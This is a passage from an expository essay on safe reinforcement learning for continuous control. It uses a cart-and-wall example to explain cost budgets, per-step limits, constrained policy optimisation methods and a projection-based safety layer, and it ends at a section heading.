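# Limiting the Cost of Each Action in Safe Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control

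## Continuous control and the risk of trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. Most of its successes so far have come in games and simulators, where a bad choice does no harm. In continuous control, the agent sends graded commands to a machine, such as a steering angle for a car or a torque for a robot arm's joint, and on real hardware a single bad command can do damage. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep the agent within safety limits. One group of methods limits the immediate cost of every action. In these methods, a separate component checks each command before the machine carries it out and changes any command that would break the limit.

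### A cart and a wall

Take a small cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. Its task is to stop on a mark 0.2 m short of the wall. Twice a second a controller reads the distance $d$ to the wall and sends a speed command $a$, which can be any number between −1 and 1 m/s, positive towards the wall. The cart is light enough to take up the new speed at once, so half a second later its distance is

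$$d' = d - 0.5\,a.$$

The *state* is the information the controller needs about the situation, here just $d$. For a heavy cart that keeps rolling after the motor cuts out, the state would also have to include its current speed. The *action* is the command $a$. After every step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. For the cart it could be $r = -|d' - 0.2|$, which is zero on the mark and falls with distance from it. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions. A very good policy for this cart is $a = 2(d - 0.2)$, cut off at the ends of the permitted range, because it puts the cart on the mark as soon as one step can reach it.

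The agent starts without that formula, using an arbitrary policy that it adjusts to raise the *return*. The return is the sum of all future rewards, weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count less. Since the return only becomes known long after the action, most algorithms for continuous control also learn to estimate it. The estimate, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The component that learns this estimate is called the *critic*.

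### Why nobody can strike out the unsafe actions

Suppose the cart must stay at least 0.1 m from the wall. If it had only three commands (full speed back, stop and full speed forward), it would be easy to test all three in each state and delete those that bring the cart too close. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that for discrete actions an engineer can do roughly this by training a classifier on logged data to predict which actions lead to violations. A continuous action can take any real value in a range, so there are infinitely many candidates to test.

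A grid of, say, twenty-one speeds would still work well for the cart, but the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of joints. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has $3^7 = 2187$ combined actions even with only three settings per joint. With eleven settings there are more than 19 million. The paper presents this as a problem for learning rather than safety, but a safety checker that goes through a list of actions would have to check that many at every time step. The deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, has one output for each possible action, and *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that this design doesn't work when there are infinitely many actions. Methods for continuous control use a network that outputs the command itself, so the algorithm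 has no list of actions to check.

An inequality can do what the list cannot. For the cart, the safe commands are those with

$$a \le 2(d - 0.1).$$

At 0.5 m from the wall, this constraint permits speeds up to 0.8 m/s. At 0.3 m it permits only 0.4 m/s, and beyond 0.6 m it permits every command the motor accepts. The boundary between safe and unsafe commands therefore depends on the state, and specifying it requires knowing how a command changes the distance. Working out this relationship is trivial for the cart but takes most of the effort for a robot arm near a person.

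### Learning by varied actions

Lillicrap and colleagues introduced an algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), that shows how learning proceeds when the action is a real number. It is an *actor-critic* method: one neural network, the actor $\mu(s)$, holds the policy and outputs a command, and a second network is the critic. At each step the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's command, executes the result, and stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state $s'$ in a memory. It then draws a random batch of stored steps and moves the critic's estimate for each of them towards the target

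$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s')),$$

the reward actually received plus the critic's own estimate of what follows. (Slowly changing copies of both networks supply the target, because the estimates otherwise tend to diverge.) Finally it changes the actor a little in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. If the critic rates 0.3 m/s above 0.4 m/s at a given distance, the actor's next command there will be slightly slower.

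The noise provides the *exploration*. Without it, the actor would always give the same command in the same state, and the critic would have no other command to compare it with. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise in which each draw resembles the one before, because a machine with inertia hardly responds to pushes that cancel each other out. Other algorithms vary the command by drawing it from a learned probability distribution. In either case, the agent has to take actions other than its current best guess.

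This noise is enough to cause an accident with the cart, even under the very good policy above, which commands 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m from the wall. Noise of +0.3 m/s raises the speed to 0.5 m/s, and the cart ends up 0.05 m from the wall, inside the forbidden strip. Noise of +0.4 m/s drives it into the wall. The risk is greater at the start of learning, because the policy itself is arbitrary. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, was introduced with the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at first and might hit people working nearby.

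### Why punishment comes too late

The obvious remedy, subtracting, say, 10 from the reward whenever the cart touches the wall, can affect learning only after the cart has hit the wall. Until then, the memory contains no penalty, and the critic estimates the value of commanding 0.6 m/s at 0.3 m by extrapolating from gentler commands, none of which caused a collision. One collision is also rarely enough. The penalty first lowers the estimate for the command that caused the contact. In a heavy cart, where the real mistake was failing to brake some seconds earlier, the penalty must then spread back through the term $\gamma Q(s', \mu(s'))$, from each state to the one before. Dalal and colleagues make the general point that even with a carefully designed reward, the agent must violate the constraints often enough for the bad outcome to spread through its value estimates.

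Making collisions rare doesn't solve this problem. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) observe in *CBF-RL* that when unsafe events are rare, the policy seldom experiences their consequences, and training becomes slow and unstable. An agent that learns safety from reward alone therefore needs to have accidents, and it learns less well when it has fewer of them.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a simulated car with continuous controls. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in another it follows a circle inside a square wall. A standard actor-critic algorithm was first trained without a safety filter. Its only deterrent was that an episode ended at the first violation, which cut off all further reward. The agent hit the walls many times before it learned to avoid them, so its running total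 of violations climbed and then flattened out. With a filter that simulated the outcome of each proposed action before allowing it, the same algorithm recorded no violations on either task in five runs with different random seeds.

That zero covers only the later training of the task policy. The filter relied on a fallback controller that Oh and colleagues had already trained with a simulator. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent with no model of its environment can learn about unsafe transitions only by making them, so violations are inevitable. They conclude that safe exploration requires at least a rough model with known bounds on its error.

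### Cost as a separate number

Another weakness of penalties in the reward is that their size is hard to choose. With the cart's original reward, touching the wall scores −0.2, the same as stopping cautiously at 0.4 m, so some penalty is necessary. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no way to work out the right trade-off from the desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so reckless driving is the best policy if trips pay well enough.

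The alternative is to record safety in a number of its own. A *cost* measures how far a state or action breaks a safety requirement, and it stays out of the reward. For the cart, with its 0.1 m strip, it could be

$$c = \max(0,\; 0.1 - d'),$$

the depth by which the cart has entered the strip. The designer then places a bound on the cost, either on its total over an episode or on its value at each step, and leaves the reward to describe the task. In OpenAI's example this means choosing an acceptable collision rate and letting the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets it.

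Ray and colleagues add that costs can carry over between tasks. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They also consider the objection that people can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function, so separating the two only moves the problem of specifying what we want. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too, which seems only a partial answer. The objection probably matters less for the quantities in continuous control, such as distances, torques and temperatures, which sensors can measure directly, than for something like "harm" in general.

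A separate cost prevents accidents only if the algorithm uses knowledge of that cost to check an action before taking it. If the algorithm instead estimates costs by trial and error, as it does rewards, it has to commit violations to learn from them.

### Where the check sits

A *safety layer* is a component that performs this check between the policy and the machine. It is also called a safety filter, shield or safeguard. With a safety layer, one pass through the control loop goes as follows.

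1. The controller observes the state. The cart is 0.3 m from the wall.
2. The policy proposes an action, including any exploration noise. The actor outputs 0.35 m/s, the noise adds 0.2, and the proposal is 0.55 m/s.
3. The safety layer predicts the consequence and corrects the proposal if necessary. At 0.55 m/s the cart would end up 0.025 m from the wall, so the layer lowers the command to 0.4 m/s, the highest safe value.
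4. The machine executes the corrected action. The cart stops exactly at the edge of the strip, 0.1 m from the wall.
5. The agent receives the reward and the new state, and the learning algorithm updates the actor and the critic.

The order of the second and third steps matters because a check made before the noise was added would have allowed the actor's output of 0.35 m/s. The cart would then have entered the strip because of the noise.

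The third step does not depend on how the proposed action was produced. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), the filter is a function of the current state and the desired input, which can come from any control algorithm. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) contrast this with action masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions, so that nothing needs correcting afterwards.

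According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots and other machines, the check must produce an answer within the control deadline, use fresh estimates of the state, and have a feasible alternative to the action the filter rejects. Stale data can cause a collision even when the safety layer works as designed. If the cart's sensor still reads 0.3 m when the true distance is 0.1 m, the layer approves 0.4 m/s and the cart hits the wall.

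### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

The very good policy for the cart never enters the strip once exploration stops, but it breaks the rule repeatedly while the noise is on. Safety during training and safety of the finished policy are therefore different properties, and a method can have either without the other. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) organise their survey, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, around this division. If learning produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, safety after convergence requires only that $\pi_n$ respect the limits, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to do so. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, using the average cost over the whole of training for the learning phase.

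How much safety during training matters depends on where the learning happens. In the CBF-RL project, Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a safety filter switched on, added a reward for staying clear of the limits, and then removed the filter. They report that the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Simulated collisions would have hurt nobody, and the filter's purpose was to shape the final policy. That policy has to be safe by itself because the filter is no longer there to stop a bad command.

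When an agent learns or continues to learn on real hardware, the layer must work from the first command, when the policy is at its worst. Ray and colleagues expected such cases to become more common, because some environments, especially those with people in them, are hard to simulate well. The layer can also stay in place after training, as Oh and colleagues recommend. The policy and the layer should then be evaluated together, because the policy alone may still propose driving into the wall.

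## A limit at every step compared with a budget for the whole episode

Suppose the cart strays 1 cm into the forbidden strip on ten separate steps of one episode, while in another episode it goes 10 cm in on a single step and touches the wall. The total cost is 0.1 in both episodes, but only the second risks damage. A bound on the total treats the two episodes alike, while a bound of, say, 0.02 on each step allows the first and forbids the second. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning bounds the total.

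### The budget

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward, a distribution of starting states, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a bound. In its most common form, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

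$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\right] \le B.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs, and $B$ is the *cumulative cost budget*. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint and explain why a budget for the whole episode is so popular. The total cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can estimate it the same way and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. In OpenAI's self-driving example, that multiple is the adjustable fine.

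A budget suits costs that add up. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) gives the example of a drone that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. A budget is a poor fit for collisions, partly because it limits only the average cost over episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, and none in the others, meets a budget of 10. Discounting loosens the bound further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a cost at the hundredth step counts for only 37% of its value, so a single cost of 27 at that step still fits within a budget of 10.

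### Costs of actions and costs of states

A cost can depend on the action alone, on the state, or on both. A limit on motor torque applies only to the action, so a controller can check it without knowing anything about the surroundings. The cart's cost depends on $d'$, the distance *after* the move, so the controller has to predict $d'$ to check it. In their survey of state-wise methods, Zhao and colleagues describe a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. This constraint depends on both the state and the action, because opening the gripper is harmless in one state and irreversible in another.

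The survey therefore attaches the cost to the whole transition and requires

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $w$ is the *per-step cost limit*. Other papers write the cost as $c(s_t,a_t)$ or just $c(s_t)$, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to build a check. If the cost depends only on the current state, it is already too late to change $c(s_t)$ when the controller chooses $a_t$. The check has to apply the limit to the next state.

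How a designer bounds a cost is separate from whether the cost concerns states or actions. One of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues call a state constraint limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. This limit is a budget, so an agent can meet it and still occasionally enter an unsafe state.

### In expectation, with high probability, with certainty

When chance affects the outcome, "at every step" can mean three different things. The weakest version limits the average cost at each time step:

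$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le w \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The limit at each step again applies to an average over episodes. If the cost at step 40 is 5 in a tenth of all episodes and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.5. This satisfies a limit of 1, even though the cost is five times the limit in a tenth of episodes.

A stronger version requires most episodes to stay within the limit throughout:

$$\Pr\left(\max_t c_t \le w\right) \ge p.$$

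The probability here has to cover the whole episode. If the steps are independent, a policy that respects the limit with probability 0.999 at each step gets through 100 steps without a violation only about 90% of the time. Even if they aren't independent, the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so keeping each step's chance below 0.01% keeps the total below 1% over 100 steps. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers mostly use approximations like this one, because constraints on whole episodes are hard to solve directly.

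The strictest version is

$$\Pr(c_t \le w) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Mathematicians say that such a limit holds *almost surely*. The limit may also vary with time, as when a car enters a street with a lower speed limit. A safety layer is meant to enforce this kind of limit, since it checks each command before it is executed rather than averaging over episodes. According to Wachi and colleagues, almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward than constraints on averages.

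### One hundred steps

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, a budget of 10, a per-step limit of 1 and no discounting, and that every episode has the same costs, so chance plays no part.

| Costs in the episode | Largest cost | Total cost | Meets the limit of 1? | Meets the budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | 0.1 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 10 once, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | no | yes |
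| 0.9 at every step | 0.9 | 90 | yes | no |

Neither bound implies the other with these numbers. For non-negative costs, a limit of $w$ guarantees only that the total is at most $Tw$, here 100, and a budget of $B$ guarantees only that no single cost exceeds $B$, here 10. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would guarantee the budget, and cutting the budget to 1 would guarantee the limit, but either change would rule out a lot of acceptable behaviour. A robot arm may need both bounds, for instance a budget for the heat that builds up in a motor and a limit on the force of each contact.

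A budget can still be rewritten as a limit that moves. Wachi and colleagues define the remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at $\eta_0 = B$ and changes by

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

They prove that an episode stays within its budget exactly when $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. In the third row of the table, eleven steps at 0.9 use up 9.9, leaving a budget of 0.1, so the twelfth step exceeds the moving limit. In the second row, a cost of 10 is allowed on the first step because the whole budget is still available, but every later cost has to be zero. The result lets the same theory cover both kinds of constraint. It still doesn't make a budget better at preventing a single severe event, and the controller has to include the remaining budget in its state.

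### Why the two coincide at zero

If costs are never negative, their sum can be zero only if each of them is zero. The same holds for averages. Suppose that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t} c_t\right] = 0, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \quad \gamma_c > 0.$$

If some $c_t$ were positive with nonzero probability, it would add a positive amount to the average, and no other term could cancel it. So every cost is zero with probability one. Kanwar and colleagues consider it intractable to require that the agent never enter an unsafe state, so they use this result to replace that constraint with a budget of zero, which existing algorithms can handle.

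The argument fails if costs can be negative. If the cart's cost had been $0.1 - d'$ without the cut-off at zero, every step far from the wall would have had a negative cost, and enough of those steps could have offset the cost of a collision.

A designer can write any fixed limit $w$ in this form by replacing the cost with its excess over the limit, $\max(0, c_t - w)$, and setting the budget for the excess to zero. The budget must be exactly zero, however. If a collision costs 10 and the undiscounted budget is 0.01, one episode in a thousand may end in a collision.

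### Changing the update instead of the action

An algorithm can apply the constraint to each action through a safety layer, or apply it when updating the policy and then execute whatever actions the updated policy proposes.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is the starting point for much of this work. After collecting a batch of episodes, it looks for a new policy with a higher return and an estimated total cost within the budget. It searches only among policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones, a set called the *trust region*, because estimates from the collected data are unreliable for policies that behave very differently. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO temporarily ignores the reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost.

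With a budget of zero, CPO tends to get stuck. Kanwar and colleagues explain that the recovery steps make the agent very cautious, and almost any improvement at the task would then temporarily raise the cost, which the constraint forbids. In a simulated task where a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards, 86% of CPO's episodes were free of violations, but its average reward was negative. In such tasks, a negative reward can mean that the robot moved away from the goal.

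Their own algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for less at each update. Let $J_c$ be the expected total cost of the current policy and $J_c^*$ the lowest expected cost within the trust region. The new policy must satisfy

$$J_c^{\text{new}} \le J_c - \beta\,(J_c - J_c^*),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and it may use the remaining freedom to raise the reward. If the current cost is 20 and the best reachable cost is 12, then $\beta = 0.75$ requires a cost of at most 14. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives back CPO. In practice the algorithm computes one step that improves reward and another that reduces cost, and takes a weighted average of the two.

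Kanwar and colleagues trained SB-TRPO for 20 million steps on each of eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a maintained successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, with five random seeds per task. At the end of training, the share of episodes without any violation was 100% for a hopping robot with a speed limit and 99% for a car driving in a circle. It was 66% to 79% on four tasks that involved pushing objects or reaching goals among hazards, and 47% on the hardest task, in which the robot had to press buttons. Several rival methods had a higher share on the button task but earned negative rewards, so SB-TRPO probably strikes a better balance between safety and reward. It is still far from satisfying a limit with probability one, as Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge for the hardest tasks.

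Rare costs are hard to learn. SB-TRPO has no critic and works directly with the totals it records. When the researchers added critics on the button task, reward rose from 1.9 to 5.0, but average cost rose from 15 to 36. They attribute this to the reward critic learning quickly from plentiful data while the cost critic had few unsafe events to learn from.

### Bounding the worst step of an episode

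SB-TRPO and CPO both work with the total cost of an episode. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO; Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead constrains the largest cost in an episode, which is within the limit exactly when every step is. ASCPO turns that maximum into a sum, since most of the theory of policy updates is about sums. The agent keeps track of the largest cost so far, and each step contributes only the amount by which it raises that maximum. Costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, the maximum.

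An earlier method by the same group, SCPO, bounded the expected value of this maximum. That leaves room for occasional very bad episodes, so ASCPO adds the variance:

$$\text{mean} + k \cdot \text{variance} \le w.$$

By a standard inequality, the maximum then stays within $w$ with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2 \psi + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any candidate policy has. To see what this demands, suppose the variance is 0.04, the limit is 1 and the designer wants 95% confidence. Then $k$ must be about 22, the variance term comes to 0.87, and the average maximum may be no higher than 0.13. The inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which is why it demands so much room.

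ASCPO's main theorem states that each exact update produces a policy with this guarantee, without any knowledge of the dynamics. In the algorithm they ran, Zhao and colleagues replaced some quantities that are hard to compute with hand-tuned settings and averaged over states, although the proof requires the worst state. When no policy in the trust region met the constraint, they used a recovery step much like CPO's. I therefore read the theorem as motivation for the algorithm rather than as a guarantee for the trained robots.

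The experiments covered 19 combinations of robots and hazards, with seven simulated robots ranging from a point on a plane to a quadrotor and a two-legged walker. ASCPO brought the average cost per episode close to zero, and did so faster than the methods it was compared with. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero for every safe method. If costs are non-negative, requiring the expected total to be zero is the same as requiring the expected maximum to be zero, or requiring a maximum that is certain to be zero. The comparison therefore shows which algorithm gets closest to a shared target, but it is weaker evidence of the benefit of constraining the variance when the limit is above zero.

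The two papers on formulations disagree about how hard per-step limits are to handle. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier than budgets, in theory and in practice, while Zhao and colleagues call state-wise safety much more difficult to achieve. The difficulty seems to depend on whether the agent has a usable model of the next step. If it does, it can test each command against the limit, but otherwise every possible transition adds a constraint that it has to learn about from experience.

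### Exploring within a budget

ASCPO, SB-TRPO and CPO learn from episodes that the current policy has just produced. Algorithms such as DDPG reuse old data, so they need fewer steps on the real machine, but they may explore with a different policy from the one they are training. In that case, a constraint on the trained policy does not limit the cost of exploring. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm called COX-Q.

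COX-Q shifts the average exploratory action towards commands that look promising, and uses a cost critic to decide how far. If the critic estimates a future cost of 9 against a budget of 10, and the estimate rises by 2 for each unit of shift, the shift is at most half a unit. If the estimate is already over budget, the algorithm looks for a direction that raises expected reward without raising expected cost. Although COX-Q adjusts individual actions, it still bounds the expected cumulative cost. In the paper's walking and running tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold and has a budget of 5 per 1,000 steps, so the budget allows a few steps of speeding in every episode.

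On those tasks, the cost incurred during data collection stayed near or below the budget, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Driving tasks were harder. In three simulated traffic scenarios, Li and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road over 512,000 training steps, excluding the first 5,120.

| Scenario | Optimistic exploration without a cost bound | COX-Q | CAL, an earlier method with cautious cost estimates |
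|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215 | 1,665 | 1,544 |
| Intersection | 3,589 | 1,123 | 739 |
| T-junction | 3,837 | 1,794 | 1,675 |

Bounding the exploration cut the number of unsafe events by about half or more, but over a thousand remained in each scenario. CAL had fewer unsafe events, though COX-Q had fewer collisions than CAL in the tests after training. These counts come from a single training run per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

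### Why violations remain during training

Li and colleagues point out that their theory assumes accurate cost estimates, and that COX-Q does not control costs effectively early in training, when data are scarce. On navigation tasks with rare costs, the critics at first underestimated the costs, and the agent exceeded its budget. The other methods have the same problem because they also learn about costs from sampled episodes. SB-TRPO only requires its intermediate policies to come closer to meeting the constraint.

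Better estimates would not remove the problem entirely, because these policies choose actions at random. SB-TRPO and COX-Q both use a normal distribution, which gives every range of commands some probability. In the cart example, the highest safe speed at 0.3 m from the wall is 0.4 m/s. Even if the policy's commands there average only 0.2 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, about 2.3% of them will exceed the limit. Over 100 such situations, the chance of at least one violation is 90%. A policy update can reduce this risk by lowering the average or narrowing the spread, but it cannot eliminate it.

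### What theory proves about learning under per-step limits

Theorists often measure the price of learning as *regret*. Let $V^*$ be the expected return of the best policy that respects the limits, and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy the agent uses in episode $k$. The regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Regret measures only lost reward, so an agent that breaks the limits can lower its regret by earning more than $V^*$. A useful theorem therefore has to bound the violations as well.

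Wachi and colleagues' overview of algorithms includes two from 2023, LSVI-NEW and MASE, that handle almost-sure limits that may change over time. They credit both with guarantees of near-optimal policies and of safety during and after training, and credit CPO with neither guarantee. Such results depend on prior knowledge. The ASCPO paper lists LSVI-NEW among the methods that need assumptions about the system's dynamics, and the state-wise survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a family of methods that start from a policy known to be safe and expand from there.

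An agent that must stay safe at every step has to know something about its commands in advance. Suppose the cart's motor may be wired backwards, so that a positive command could move the cart either way. If the cart is exactly 0.1 m from the wall, only a zero command is safe in both cases. An agent that didn't know that zero means "stop" couldn't be sure that any first command was safe.

At 0.3 m there is more room. Stopping is safe and leaves 0.2 m to spare. If the agent also knows that a change of 1 m/s in the command alters the next distance by at most 0.5 m, then every command up to

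$$\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4 \text{ m/s}$$

in either direction is safe, whichever way the motor is wired. One such move reveals the wiring. A bound of this kind on how fast an outcome can change is a *Lipschitz bound*, and several of the methods with guarantees rely on one. The calculation needs the measured distance, because the cart's cost is zero everywhere outside the strip and gives no warning of how close the strip is. It also becomes very cautious when the bound is loose. If the agent could assume only that the distance changes by at most 5 m for each 1 m/s, the safe range would shrink to 0.04 m/s, and learning would be correspondingly slow.

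## The safety layer: the smallest change that meets the limit

A single worst-case bound on how fast a distance can change is too cautious in states where commands have a weaker effect. Dalal and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate the effect of a command in each state. Their safety layer uses this estimate to find the smallest correction to the command that keeps the predicted value within its limit. Later researchers have extended the layer, and many use it as a baseline.

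### Predicting the next signal

A *safety signal* is a measured quantity that must stay within a limit, such as a distance, a torque or a temperature. Let $\bar c_i(s)$ be the value of signal $i$ in state $s$, and $C_i$ its upper limit. (For a quantity with a lower limit, such as the distance to a wall, the signal is the negative of that quantity.) The layer predicts the next value with

$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a.$$

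The vector $g_i(s)$ is the *sensitivity*. For each component of the action, it gives the rise in the signal per unit increase in that component. The product $g_i(s)^\top a$ multiplies each component by its sensitivity and adds up the results. The light cart has a single sensitivity, which is 0.5 in every state. A robot arm's sensitivities change with its pose, so a neural network computes them from the state. The action isn't an input to this network, so the prediction is linear in the action even if it depends on the state in a complicated way.

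To train the network, Dalal and colleagues placed the agent at a random location and let it take random actions until it ran out of time or violated a constraint. They recorded 1,000 such episodes for each task and chose the network's weights to minimise the squared prediction error,

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \left(\bar c_i(s') - \bar c_i(s) - g_i(s)^\top a\right)^2.$$

A network with one hidden layer of ten units was enough. The method needs only single transitions, so in principle it could use logs from an existing plant, even if nobody can describe mathematically how the operators chose their actions.

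Varied data mattered more than an accurate fit. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted held-out data better, but the safety layer performed worse. A low prediction error on logged data is therefore not enough to show that a safety layer will work, especially if the logs come from a controller that always reacts the same way.

Random actions on a real machine would also be dangerous. Dalal and colleagues compare the end of an episode to the way a cautious backup controller takes over in industrial systems once a warning threshold is crossed. Without such a backup, collecting the data could cause the accidents that the layer is meant to prevent.

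### The smallest correction

Let $\mu(s)$ be the action that the policy proposes. The layer executes the solution of

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its solution is the *projection* of the proposal onto the set of actions that meet the constraints. An iterative solver can compute it at every time step, as in the earlier method OptLayer. Dalal and colleagues derived a formula that replaces the solver when at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that the constraint forces the action away from the proposal.

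The derivation takes three steps. With one active constraint, and leaving out the index $i$ and the state, the Lagrangian is

$$L(a,\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-\mu\|^2 + \lambda\left(\bar c + g^\top a - C\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

At the minimum its derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, so

$$a^* - \mu + \lambda g = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda g.$$

The correction moves the action directly against the sensitivity vector, because that direction lowers the signal most for a given change in the action. An active constraint also holds with equality, since a larger correction would be unnecessary:

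$$\bar c + g^\top(\mu - \lambda g) = C.$$

Solving for the multiplier $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c + g^\top \mu - C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

The numerator is how far the proposal would overshoot the limit. If it is negative, the proposal is acceptable and the multiplier is zero.

Take a signal of 0.85 with a limit of 0.9, a sensitivity of $(0.1, 0.05)$ and a proposed action of $(1, 0.5)$. The predicted signal is

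$$0.85 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975,$$

which overshoots the limit by 0.075. Since $g^\top g = 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125$, the multiplier is $0.075 / 0.0125 = 6$, and the layer executes

$$a^* = (1, 0.5) - 6 \times (0.1, 0.05) = (0.4, 0.2).$$

The predicted signal is then exactly 0.9, and the action has moved a distance of 0.67. Lowering only the first component would have required a change of 0.75, and lowering only the second a change of 1.5.

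In this example the corrected action points in the same direction as the proposal, because the proposal was parallel to the sensitivity vector. Usually the correction changes the direction. For a proposal of $(0.5, 1)$ the multiplier is 4 and the layer executes $(0.1, 0.8)$, which removes four fifths of the first component and one fifth of the second. If the components were steering and throttle, the car would take a different path. The result also depends on the units of the action, since the formula treats a unit of steering as equal to a unit of throttle.

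The formula takes three lines of code and almost no computing time. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, so a learning algorithm can pass gradients through it. Dalal and colleagues had first tried a network that took both the state and the action as inputs. They used gradient descent at every time step to search for a safe action. This method corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow and sensitive to the step size, and it could miss the closest safe action.

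### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two kinds of task. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent set the velocity of a ball inside an interval or cube with sides of length 1. It had to keep the ball close to a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent fired thrusters to reach a fixed target, either in a corridor between parallel walls or in a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended if the ball left its region or the spaceship's bow touched a wall.

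The layer enforced a stricter limit than the task did. It kept the ball at least 0.1 from the boundary and the spaceship at least 0.05 from the walls of a corridor 1 wide.

The researchers trained DDPG with the layer, without it, and with a penalty for coming close to the boundary. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and ran every variant with 10 random seeds. The penalty was on the scale of the task reward, at −1 in the Ball tasks and −1,000 in the Spaceship tasks. After each training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

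With the layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation on any task or seed. A substantial share of episodes still ended in violations when penalties were used instead, whatever their width, and the best width varied from task to task without a clear pattern. The layer also sped up learning. On the Spaceship tasks, it was the only variant that led to a useful policy. The agent earned its 1,000 points only on reaching the target, and without the layer it kept hitting a wall and starting again. Penalties made the results worse on these tasks, with strongly negative returns.

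These were favourable conditions for a linear layer. The actions had at most three components, the signals were distances to fixed walls, and in the Ball tasks velocity commands changed those distances almost proportionally. The violation counts cover only the evaluation episodes, not the pre-training, in which random actions could cross the boundary. The comparison with penalties is also limited, because the researchers varied the width of the zone but not the size of the penalty, and a different size might have done better.

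### Momentum, legs and yes-or-no costs

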